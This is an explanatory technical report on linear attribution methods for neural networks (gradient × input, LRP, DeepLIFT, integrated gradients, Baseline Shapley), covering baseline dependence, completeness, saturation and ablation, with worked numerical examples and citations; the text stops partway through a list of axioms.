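# Linear attribution of neural network outputs and its dependence on a baseline

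## What does it mean to attribute a network's output to its parts?

Linear attribution explains a neural network's output by writing it as a sum of contributions, one for each part of the network or its input. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a prompt, single neurons or groups of weights. Researchers compute the contributions from gradients, treating the network as linear either overall or over each of many small steps. Every such sum accounts for the difference between the network's output and the output it would have produced at a reference point, called the baseline. Changing the baseline can change the explanation, even for the same network and input.

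A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as pixel intensities or the vectors that represent words, and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The last layer produces one score per class in a classifier, or one per possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. These raw scores, which the network then converts into probabilities, are called logits. An attribution explains a single number, so the person running it first chooses one, such as a logit, to be f(x).

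Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the attribution of a prediction at input x, relative to a baseline input x′, as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ. The definition extends to activations and weights, each with its own baseline value. If we cut the network at a middle layer, everything after the cut is a function of the activations there, and if we hold the input fixed, the output is a function of the weights. This report uses "component" for anything that receives an attribution. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that work on inputs and work on internal components developed in separate communities with separate vocabularies but used much the same techniques. They also include attribution to training examples,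 but that concerns how the weights came about rather than what the network computes with them.

A developer whose image classifier gives a wrong label can use attribution to look for the pixels responsible, and a doctor can compare the regions behind a diagnosis with their own reading of the scan. An auditor may want to know whether an X-ray model relies on a watermark, or whether a lending model relies on something it should ignore. Researchers also use attribution to narrow the thousands of components inside a language model down to a circuit, a small subset that accounts for some behaviour. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs, which "(partially) reveal" the internal steps behind an output. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) applies attribution to learned features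 to study why a model misbehaves.

### The linear case

The model f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 outputs 9 for the input x = (1, 2). One way to attribute this output, familiar from regression, is to multiply each coefficient by its input, which credits x₁ with 2 and x₂ with 6. These credits sum to 8, and the intercept supplies the remaining 1. The blog post *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes this method as common practice and points out that it implicitly uses a baseline, an input with no features. Here the baseline is (0, 0), and the 8 units are the difference between f(1, 2) = 9 and f(0, 0) = 1.

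Nothing forces the comparison to start from zero. For any linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and any baseline x′, subtracting one output from the other cancels the intercept b and leaves

f(x) − f(x′) = w₁(x₁ − x′₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ).

The contribution of feature i is its own term, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For the model above, three baselines give three answers:

| Baseline x′ | f(x′) | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Sum | f(x) − f(x′) |
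|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2(1 − 0) = 2 | 3(2 − 0) = 6 | 8 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2(1 − 1) = 0 | 3(2 − 0) = 6 | 6 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 2(1 − 2) = −2 | 3(2 − 1) = 3 | 1 | 9 − 8 = 1 |

Each pair of attributions sums to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ gets an attribution of zero because it has the same value in both inputs. With the baseline (2, 1), it gets a negative attribution because its value is lower than in the baseline, which reduces the output. Even in a linear model with nothing hidden, x₁'s contribution is undefined until a baseline is chosen.

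Always using zero doesn't remove the dependence on a baseline, because the position of zero is a convention. Suppose we measure the first input from 2 instead of from 0, writing u = x₁ − 2. The same model is now 2u + 3x₂ + 5, the same input has u = −1, and the output is still 9. Multiplying coefficient by value now gives the first input a credit of −2 instead of 2. The same thing happens in practice whenever engineers standardise their data by subtracting the average. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that for a simple weather-like system, the all-zero input in raw units is a state the system never visits, whereas after standardising, zero is the average state.

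Completeness alone does not determine how much to attribute to each feature. With a baseline of (0, 0), giving all 8 units to x₁ and none to x₂ would also be complete. Together with completeness, two further requirements make the attribution unique once the baseline is fixed. A feature on which the function does not depend must get zero, and the attribution of a sum of functions must be the sum of their attributions, a property known as linearity. The function f is the sum of 2x₁, 3x₂ and 1. Only x₁ affects the first piece, so x₁ must receive that piece's entire change, 2(x₁ − x′₁). Likewise, x₂ must receive 3(x₂ − x′₂), and the constant contributes nothing. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the four gradient-based methods they studied, and a fifth that works by removing features,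 all give the same attributions on a linear model when they share a zero baseline.

### From coefficients to gradients

The closest thing a deep network has to a linear function's coefficients is its gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. In a linear function these rates are constant and equal the coefficients, but in a deep network they vary with the input values, so no input has a single coefficient.

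The first-order Taylor approximation turns the gradient into an attribution. Close to the actual input x, the function is nearly its value at x plus gradient times change:

f(z) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (zᵢ − xᵢ).

Put the baseline x′ in place of z and rearrange, and the result is

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Each term on the right is the contribution of one feature, as in the linear case but with a local slope in place of the coefficient. With x′ = 0, the terms become gradient × input, one of the oldest and simplest attribution methods. A single forward and backward pass through the network gives all the partial derivatives, whereas testing features one by one takes a separate run for each.

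The approximation is good near x, but a useful baseline is often far from x. If the function has flattened out at the actual input (saturation), the slope there can be close to zero even though the input mattered a great deal. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. How much attribution methods can differ depends on how curved the function is. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for smooth enough models, any attribution that meets requirements like those above equals gradient × input plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear.

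### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

Someone who asks which feature mattered most may want to know any of three things: how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a feature (sensitivity), how much of the output is due to the feature relative to a baseline (contribution), or what the output would be without it (removal). Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then relative to a baseline of zero, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but sensitivity is useful for deciding what to change and contribution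 for explaining how the total came about.

Higgs and colleagues tested how much this distinction matters in a trained network. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three coupled equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The forecasts were almost perfect. Across 500 states of the system, plain gradients and methods of the gradient × input kind were close to uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. When the signs of the scores were dropped, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. The low signed correlation is partly arithmetic, because two of the three variables swing symmetrically around zero, so multiplying a gradient by them flips its sign about half the time. A reader who mistook one kind of score for the other would still get the direction of influence wrong about half the time.

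The sign of a contribution is especially easy to misread. In the table above, x₁ has a contribution of −2 against the baseline (2, 1), although raising x₁ always raises the output. Against (1, 0) its contribution is 0, although the output is sensitive to it. In a linear model, dividing the contribution by the change in the feature recovers the slope, as long as the feature differs from its baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no comparable method exists for model classes as rich as neural networks. The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features. For such methods, there are models with identical attributions where one model's output rises with the feature and the other's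 falls, so the attribution alone cannot guarantee a better-than-random guess about the direction. This is a worst-case result, and it does not make every attribution misleading. The paper does cite a real example of the mistake, a study of clinical trials that took contributions near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome.

Removal looks like the most direct of the three, since one can simply do it. Ablation means replacing a component's value, running the network again and measuring the change in output. In a linear model, setting xᵢ to its baseline value changes the output by exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so removal and contribution agree, which is probably why people so often treat them as the same thing. They differ once features interact. The functions x₁x₂ and max(x₁, x₂) both output 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at a baseline of zero, so a complete attribution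 must sum to 1 for each. For the product, setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the removal effects sum to 2. For the maximum, setting either input to zero changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1, so the removal effects sum to 0.

None of the three quantities is a causal effect in the outside world. Most of a patient's predicted risk may be attributed to one measurement, yet treating the patient to change that measurement may not help. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard confusing attribution with causation as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

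In language models, a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the final step that turns the total into logits is close to linear. The direct effect of an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) on the correct token's logit is therefore again a coefficient times a value, with a head that writes nothing as the baseline. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compares this direct effect with the effect of ablating the head. It gives the example of a head whose direct effect is 0.5 logits but whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components change their outputs and make up the other 0.3. This effect is known as self-repair. The paper found it in models of several families and sizes, but it varied widely from token to token, and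 on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Removal also needs a reference value, because the network still needs some value in place of the removed component's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with its average, and resample ablation with its value on some other text. Activation patching is a related method in which the experimenter chooses that other text. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put these choices on one scale in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They pair a true statement with a false twin and record a neuron's activation on each. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its actual value, −1 moves it to the twin's value, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the actual statement and 1 on the twin. Replacing it with an average of 3 is then a dose of 0, while replacing it with zero is a dose of −1.5, which is past the twin's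 value. Two researchers can therefore both say they "removed" this neuron when they have changed its activation by different amounts.

Ahmad and colleagues used the scale to argue for a simpler account of self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely to have a single explanation. In four language models, they found neurons that already counteract an important earlier neuron, in proportion to its signal, while the model runs normally. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposing effect, which looks like compensation. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those counteracted the earlier neuron in this way. They had chosen the 81 units for their link to words of truth and falsity, so the proportions may not carry over to other units or tasks. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the effects at doses in between. The response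 levels off beyond −1, where the zero ablation in the example above would fall, and the straight line no longer holds.

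## How well does a single gradient explain an output?

A single gradient accounts for an output exactly if the network is linear from the baseline to the input. Deep networks rarely are, but four well-known methods still attribute an output with one backward pass: plain gradients, gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. They treat linear layers in much the same way and differ mainly in the slope they use at nonlinear steps. That choice of slope can introduce a baseline the user didn't choose.

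### Where a ReLU network is linear

A ReLU has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. Once we know which ReLUs in a network are on, we can replace each one with multiplication by 1 or 0, and all the layers collapse into one linear function. The inputs that share the same pattern of on and off form a region, and throughout that region

f(x) = J · x + c,

where J is the gradient and c is a constant, the region's bias term.

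The function f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is a small network with two ReLUs and one bias, the −1. At the input (2, 1) the ReLUs receive 2 and 1, so both are on and the output is 2·2 + 3·1 = 7. Everywhere in this region,

f = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3(x₁ − x₂) = 5x₁ − x₂ − 2.

The gradient is (5, −1) and the bias term is −2. At (1, 2) the second ReLU is off, so the network computes a different linear function, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.

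At (2, 1), gradient × input gives 10 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. These sum to 9, but the output is 7. The difference is the bias term, so gradient × input sums to the output only when the bias term is zero. The implicit baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0, so a complete attribution would have to sum to 7, the change in output from that baseline. Gradient × input does not, because the first ReLU is off at (0, 0) and the slopes measured at (2, 1) do not hold there.

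Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of a ReLU network without biases exactly equals its gradient times its input, because doubling the input doubles the output. With biases, the missing term c is the sum of each bias times the output's gradient with respect to that bias. In the example, the output changes by 2 for each unit of the bias, so the bias of −1 accounts for −2. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, arranges the same numbers in a matrix with one row per class, one column per input and a final column for all the biases together. Each row sums exactly to its class's logit. At almost every input, two networks that compute the same function nearby have the same matrix, even if their architectures differ. Gradient × input plus a bias column therefore describes exactly what a ReLU network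 computes near an input, though Armenta does not claim that it is a good explanation.

### Four rules for the backward pass

Plain gradients follow the ordinary chain rule, multiplying by the weight at each linear step and by the local slope at each nonlinear one. Image researchers call the result a saliency map, and Higgs and colleagues point out that weather forecasters know the same quantity as adjoint sensitivity. It has no baseline because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

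**Gradient × input** multiplies that result by the input, with the implicit zero baseline described earlier.

**LRP** starts from the output and passes it backwards as "relevance", its name for attribution. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation requirement, which many different rules can meet. In their basic rule, neuron i sends zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, whose total input is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. Neuron i then gets back a matching share of j's relevance:

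Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

In the example, the output of 7 splits into 4 for the first ReLU and 3 for the second. The first ReLU's input of 2 consists of 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias, so its relevance of 4 splits into 4, 2 and −2. The second ReLU's input of 1 consists of 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so its relevance of 3 splits into 6 and −3. In total, x₁ gets 10, x₂ gets −1 and the bias gets −2. The ε-LRP version adds a small number ε to the denominator to keep relevance from becoming very large when zⱼ is close to zero. Other versions weight positive and negative contributions differently.

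**DeepLIFT** (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) requires the user to specify a baseline input x′. It runs the network once on the baseline and records every neuron's activation. In the backward pass, the multiplier for a linear step is its weight. For a nonlinear step g, the "rescale rule" uses the change in output divided by the change in input, (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′), where z and z′ are the step's inputs when the network runs on the actual input x and on x′. To get an input feature's attribution, DeepLIFT takes the product of the multipliers along each path from that feature to the output, sums these products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's value in x − x′.

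With a baseline of (0, 0), the first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The second ReLU's multiplier is 1. This gives x₁ an attribution of 2(2·⅔ + 3) ≈ 8.67 and x₂ an attribution of 2·⅔ − 3 ≈ −1.67, which sum to 7.

| Method | Slope at a nonlinear step g | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | g′(z) | 5 | −1 | none | none |
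| Gradient × input | g′(z) | 10 | −1 | left out (−2) | zero, implicit |
| ε-LRP | g(z) / z | 10 | −1 | −2 | zero, implicit |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′) | 8.67 | −1.67 | 0 | stated by the user |

### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues derived the slopes in this table. They proved that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are both ordinary backpropagation with a different slope at each nonlinearity, followed by multiplication by the input or by its difference from the baseline. Their result also shows that LRP has a baseline, although Bach and colleagues had presented it as needing no point other than the input. LRP uses the slope g(z)/z, which is the average slope of g between 0 and z when g(0) = 0, so each neuron's input is measured relative to zero.

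For a ReLU, g(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP therefore equals gradient × input, provided the biases are in the denominators and ε is negligible. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) had already proved this in *Not Just A Black Box*. Ancona and colleagues also showed that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline equals ε-LRP if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity passes through the origin, because each neuron's activation on the baseline is then zero. All three methods thus agree in a bias-free ReLU network. In the example, a single bias causes DeepLIFT to give 8.67 while the other two methods give 10.

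The agreement breaks down quickly under other conditions. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, equals 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01 its slope is about 0.25, but g(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful attributions in networks built from sigmoids. DeepLIFT lost completeness in recurrent networks, whose gates multiply one activation by another.

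How closely gradient × input matches LRP also depends on the LRP rule. In the weather-like ReLU network of Higgs and colleagues, gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with ε-LRP. The correlation fell to 0.68 when they changed just one layer to a rule that passes on only positive contributions. A report of LRP results is therefore incomplete unless it states which rules were used.

### What happens to the credit for biases

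The biases are the same for every input, but the bias term c differs from region to region because the input determines which ReLUs are on, and so which biases reach the output. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies LRP to models that process both images and text, nevertheless omits the biases on the ground that they carry no input-specific information.

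Srinivas and Fleuret keep the biases and credit them to individual neurons. For image networks, their FullGrad method adds these credits to the input's map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the usual implementation drops the biases of the fully connected layers and rescales the maps, so the final map no longer sums exactly to the output.

*Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the credit between biases and inputs. At each ReLU, it credits the biases with only what they would have produced without any input, and divides the rest among the inputs. If it divides the rest in proportion to the inputs' signed contributions, the method is equivalent to DeepLIFT's rescale rule with a zero baseline, at least in a plain ReLU network. For the example, it again gives 8.67 and −1.67.

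Yang and colleagues tested the change by deleting the words with the highest attributions and measuring how far the probability of the predicted label fell. They used the signed shares except where these became numerically unstable. Reassigning the bias credit raised the score from 48.9 to 57.7 on short film reviews and from 81.6 to 87.1 on long ones, but only from 67.0 to 68.0 on translation. The treatment of biases can evidently change which words rank highest, though this is only one kind of test.

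### When the slope is zero but the input mattered

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, and the only input must be responsible for all of that change.

The gradient at the input is 0, which gives an attribution of 0 × 2 = 0. The gradient at the baseline is 1, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. For DeepLIFT, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 1/2. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the function's output. Integrated gradients also gives 1.

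In a ReLU network, ε-LRP equals gradient × input, so it does not step across flat regions as DeepLIFT does, although Sundararajan and colleagues grouped LRP with DeepLIFT as a method that does. The ReLU outputs 0 here, so it receives no relevance, and the constant 1 receives all of it.

Srinivas and Fleuret defend crediting the constant. The network is the constant 1 around x = 2, and crediting it requires no baseline. They also proved that scores for the inputs alone cannot, in general, both determine the output and depend only on the linear function of the current region. That function has one number per input plus a constant, so one score per input is too few. Still, their answer does little to explain why the output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, since the constant is the same at both points.

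A gradient can also overstate an input's contribution just after a ReLU turns on. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input is 0 at x = 9.99. At x = 10.01 it is 10.01, with −10 left for the bias, although the output is only 0.01. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives 0.01. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this effect in a network trained to find short patterns in simulated DNA, where gradient × input could assign too much importance to weak matches. On handwritten digits, however, it performed about as well as integrated gradients, which they took to suggest that neither this problem nor the previous one was common there.

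For a network that computes the smaller of two inputs, DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives the smaller input all the credit, although both inputs are needed to raise the output from zero. To address this, Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input half the credit.

### Why researchers usually attribute logits

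Some functions are flat over most of their range. The sigmoid and tanh flatten at both ends, which matters in recurrent networks that use them as gates. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, flattens whenever the model is confident. In a two-class model, a logit of 10 gives a probability of about 0.99995 and a slope of about 0.00005. The gradient of the probability is then close to zero for every input, including the ones that made the model confident.

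DeepLIFT avoids the zero slope, but completeness requires its scores to sum to the change in the output, which for a probability is at most 1. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zero. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1 and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still 1, and each gets 0.25. The contribution of x₁ to the logit is 100 in both cases, so scores for the logit are easier to compare across inputs.

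Logits also have a drawback, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An input that raises all the logits equally therefore gets credit without affecting the prediction. To correct for this, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract an input's average contribution over all classes. Another option is to attribute the difference between two logits, such as those of the right answer and the most likely wrong answer.

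### Transformers and frozen multipliers

Explaining logits instead of probabilities avoids only the final softmax. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has another softmax inside every attention head, which turns scores into weights that set how much information to take from each token. If one token has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores have almost no effect. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious failure. When the scores are large but similar, the weights look evenly spread, and the gradient barely reflects the large effect that removing one token would have.

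Attention also multiplies activations together, so a transformer is not linear within a region even if all its other nonlinearities are ReLUs. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) is 24, but gradient × input gives 24 to each input, for a total of 72. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. This restores the right total, but the result depends on the order of multiplication, so two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations. You et al. show that computing (x₁x₂)x₃ gives attributions of 6, 6 and 12, while x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6.

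Freezing some of the multipliers can avoid both problems. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with ReLUs becomes linear for a given input if we hold the attention weights and the scale factor in layer normalisation (the step that keeps activations at a standard size) at their actual values. The formula J · x + c then applies again, but the attribution ignores how the input determined the attention weights.

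The effect of freezing these quantities seems to vary by task and by test. When Yang and colleagues froze them while computing integrated gradients, the score on their deletion test rose from 30.6 to 46.1 on long film reviews but fell slightly on translation. In BERT, a language model from 2018, a study by You and colleagues found that LRP with frozen attention weights matched the effect of removing tokens better than AttnLRP did. Freezing helped most in the middle and late layers. But AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of their attributions.

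### Which of these methods are still in use

Plain gradients and gradient × input are still standard points of comparison, and the 2026 review by Higgs and colleagues covers both as current tools in the earth sciences. LRP has changed the most since it was introduced. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate the effects of activation patching in language models. Its rules hold the attention weights and normalisation scales constant. For GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, they hold the ratio of output to input constant, which is the same g(z)/z as in ε-LRP.

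On a task in which GPT-2 Large must complete a sentence with the right name, estimates from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects of the outputs of the MLP layers (the layers between attention steps), while LRP estimates had a correlation of 0.956. This is the most striking case reported, and the gains were smaller for attention outputs. It shows that a single backward pass can work well deep inside a network where the true gradient is almost useless.

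Other recent work makes LRP easier to run. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP for forecasting models by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, much as Ancona and colleagues proposed. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP rules to the record of operations that software keeps for computing gradients, so users don't have to adapt the method to each architecture.

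DeepLIFT appears less often under its own name, but its rules remain part of DeepSHAP. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT from a single baseline to a distribution of baselines. Higgs and colleagues list DeepSHAP among the approximations that practitioners use when exact SHAP values would take too long to compute.

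## Why integrate gradients along a path, and do the axioms pick out one method?

A gradient at a single point can give an input too little credit or too much, as the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) showed. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over all the points between the baseline and the input, and its attributions sum to the change in output. Other methods' attributions also sum to this change, so researchers have tried to show that IG is the only method that satisfies a list of reasonable requirements, or axioms. Infinitely many methods satisfy the most widely accepted axioms. Further axioms can narrow the choice to IG, but a different set of axioms narrows it to another method.

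### Averaging the slope

IG moves all the features together along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A fraction t of the way along, the point is x′ + t(x − x′). The attribution of feature i is the feature's total change times the average of its partial derivative along the line:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In a linear model the derivative is constant, so the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). In the saturated network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

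Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output a fraction t of the way along. By the chain rule,

h′(t) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IGᵢ.

The proof of completeness needs the network to have a gradient at almost every point on the line. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that having a gradient almost everywhere in the input space, which Sundararajan and colleagues assumed was enough, does not guarantee this. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so it has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and IG is undefined there. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions with bounded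 steepness, which include common networks, as long as the line does not run along a kink.

### How accurate is the numerical sum?

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advised users to check that the attributions add up to the change in output, and to increase m if they don't.

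For a ReLU network, the integral can also be computed exactly. The line crosses a finite number of regions, and the gradient is constant in each, so one gradient per region is enough. Take the earlier example f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The first ReLU turns on a third of the way along the line. The gradient is (3, −3) before that point and (5, −1) after it, which averages over the path to (13/3, −5/3). Multiplying by the input gives attributions of about 8.67 and −1.67, which sum to 7. Approximating the integral with four points, at t = ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, gives 9 and −1.5, which sum to 7.5.

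In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) used the exact method to measure the error of the usual sum in three networks that classify small photographs. Even with enough points to pass the completeness check, the attributions were off by 24% to 45% on average, presumably because errors in different pixels cancel in the total. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the individual attributions are right.

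The line crossed between about 2,600 and 14,000 regions on average, but getting within 5% of the exact answer took far fewer points. The ordinary sum needed 137, 150 and 269 points for the three networks, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, needed 92, 92 and 223. It is a better default than the ordinary sum, although it did worse on some images.

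### From sharing costs to sharing credit

Economists had the formula for IG decades before machine learning researchers used it. In a cost-sharing problem, several participants each demand some amount of a service, and f gives the total cost of meeting their demands. In their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the method now named after them. It raises all the demands proportionally from zero and charges each participant the average marginal cost along the way for each unit they demand. This is IG with a zero baseline if features replace demands and the network's output replaces the cost.

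Shapley had earlier solved a simpler problem, in which each player either takes part or doesn't. A player's Shapley value is its average effect on the total when players are added one at a time in a random order. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the name Baseline Shapley for one way of applying this to a model. In this method, adding a feature means switching it directly from its baseline value to its actual value.

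Suppose we cut each feature's change into m equal pieces and treat every piece as a separate player. As m grows, adding the pieces in a random order changes all the features in nearly equal proportion. So for a smooth function, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's pieces approaches that feature's IG attribution.

### Three answers for one function

The function f = x₁²x₂ shows how the methods differ. It equals 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Its partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂ and x₁².

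**Gradient × input** uses the derivatives at (1, 1), which are 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the inputs gives attributions of 2 and 1, which sum to 3 although the output changes by only 1.

IG averages the derivatives along the line (t, t), which are 2t² and t². These averages are ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3 and ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3, so the attributions are (2/3, 1/3).

**Baseline Shapley** evaluates f only at the corners of the square. If x₁ is switched on first, the output stays at f(1, 0) = 0 and then rises to 1 when x₂ is switched on, so x₂ receives the full attribution of 1. In the other order, x₁ receives it, because f(0, 1) = 0. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

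Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, derive the general rule for products of powers with a zero baseline. IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents, while Baseline Shapley divides it equally among the features that appear. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and Baseline Shapley gives it half. They consider the equal split naive, but setting either feature to zero removes the entire output, so someone who cares about the effect of removing a feature could reasonably prefer it.

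The two methods also differ in how they treat copies of a feature. If we write x₁²x₂ as a·b·x₂ and feed x₁ in twice, as a and b, both methods give each of the three factors 1/3. Under IG, the two copies together get 2/3, the same as x₁ got before. Under Baseline Shapley, the total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although the model has not changed.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) showed in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods agree on sums of one-feature functions and on products in which each feature appears once. They then simulated data from two formulas, one with interactions and one without, and trained ReLU networks on it. The differences between the methods were modest, and at most slightly larger for the networks than for the formulas. They recommended Baseline Shapley because it also works on decision trees, which have no useful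 gradients.

The practical case for IG is stronger for images. Computing the exact Shapley value requires running the network on every combination of features, which is infeasible for thousands of pixels, although sampling can estimate it. Baseline Shapley also runs the network on images that are part photograph and part black, whereas IG runs it on dimmed versions of the whole photograph, which are probably more like the images it was trained on.

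### Which axioms does each method satisfy?

All three methods satisfy linearity and give zero attribution to any feature that the function does not use. They also satisfy *implementation invariance*, which requires the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT violates this requirement by comparing ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which always have the same output. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, while IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

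Four further axioms are less familiar:

- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
- *Affine scale invariance*: changing a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change its attribution.
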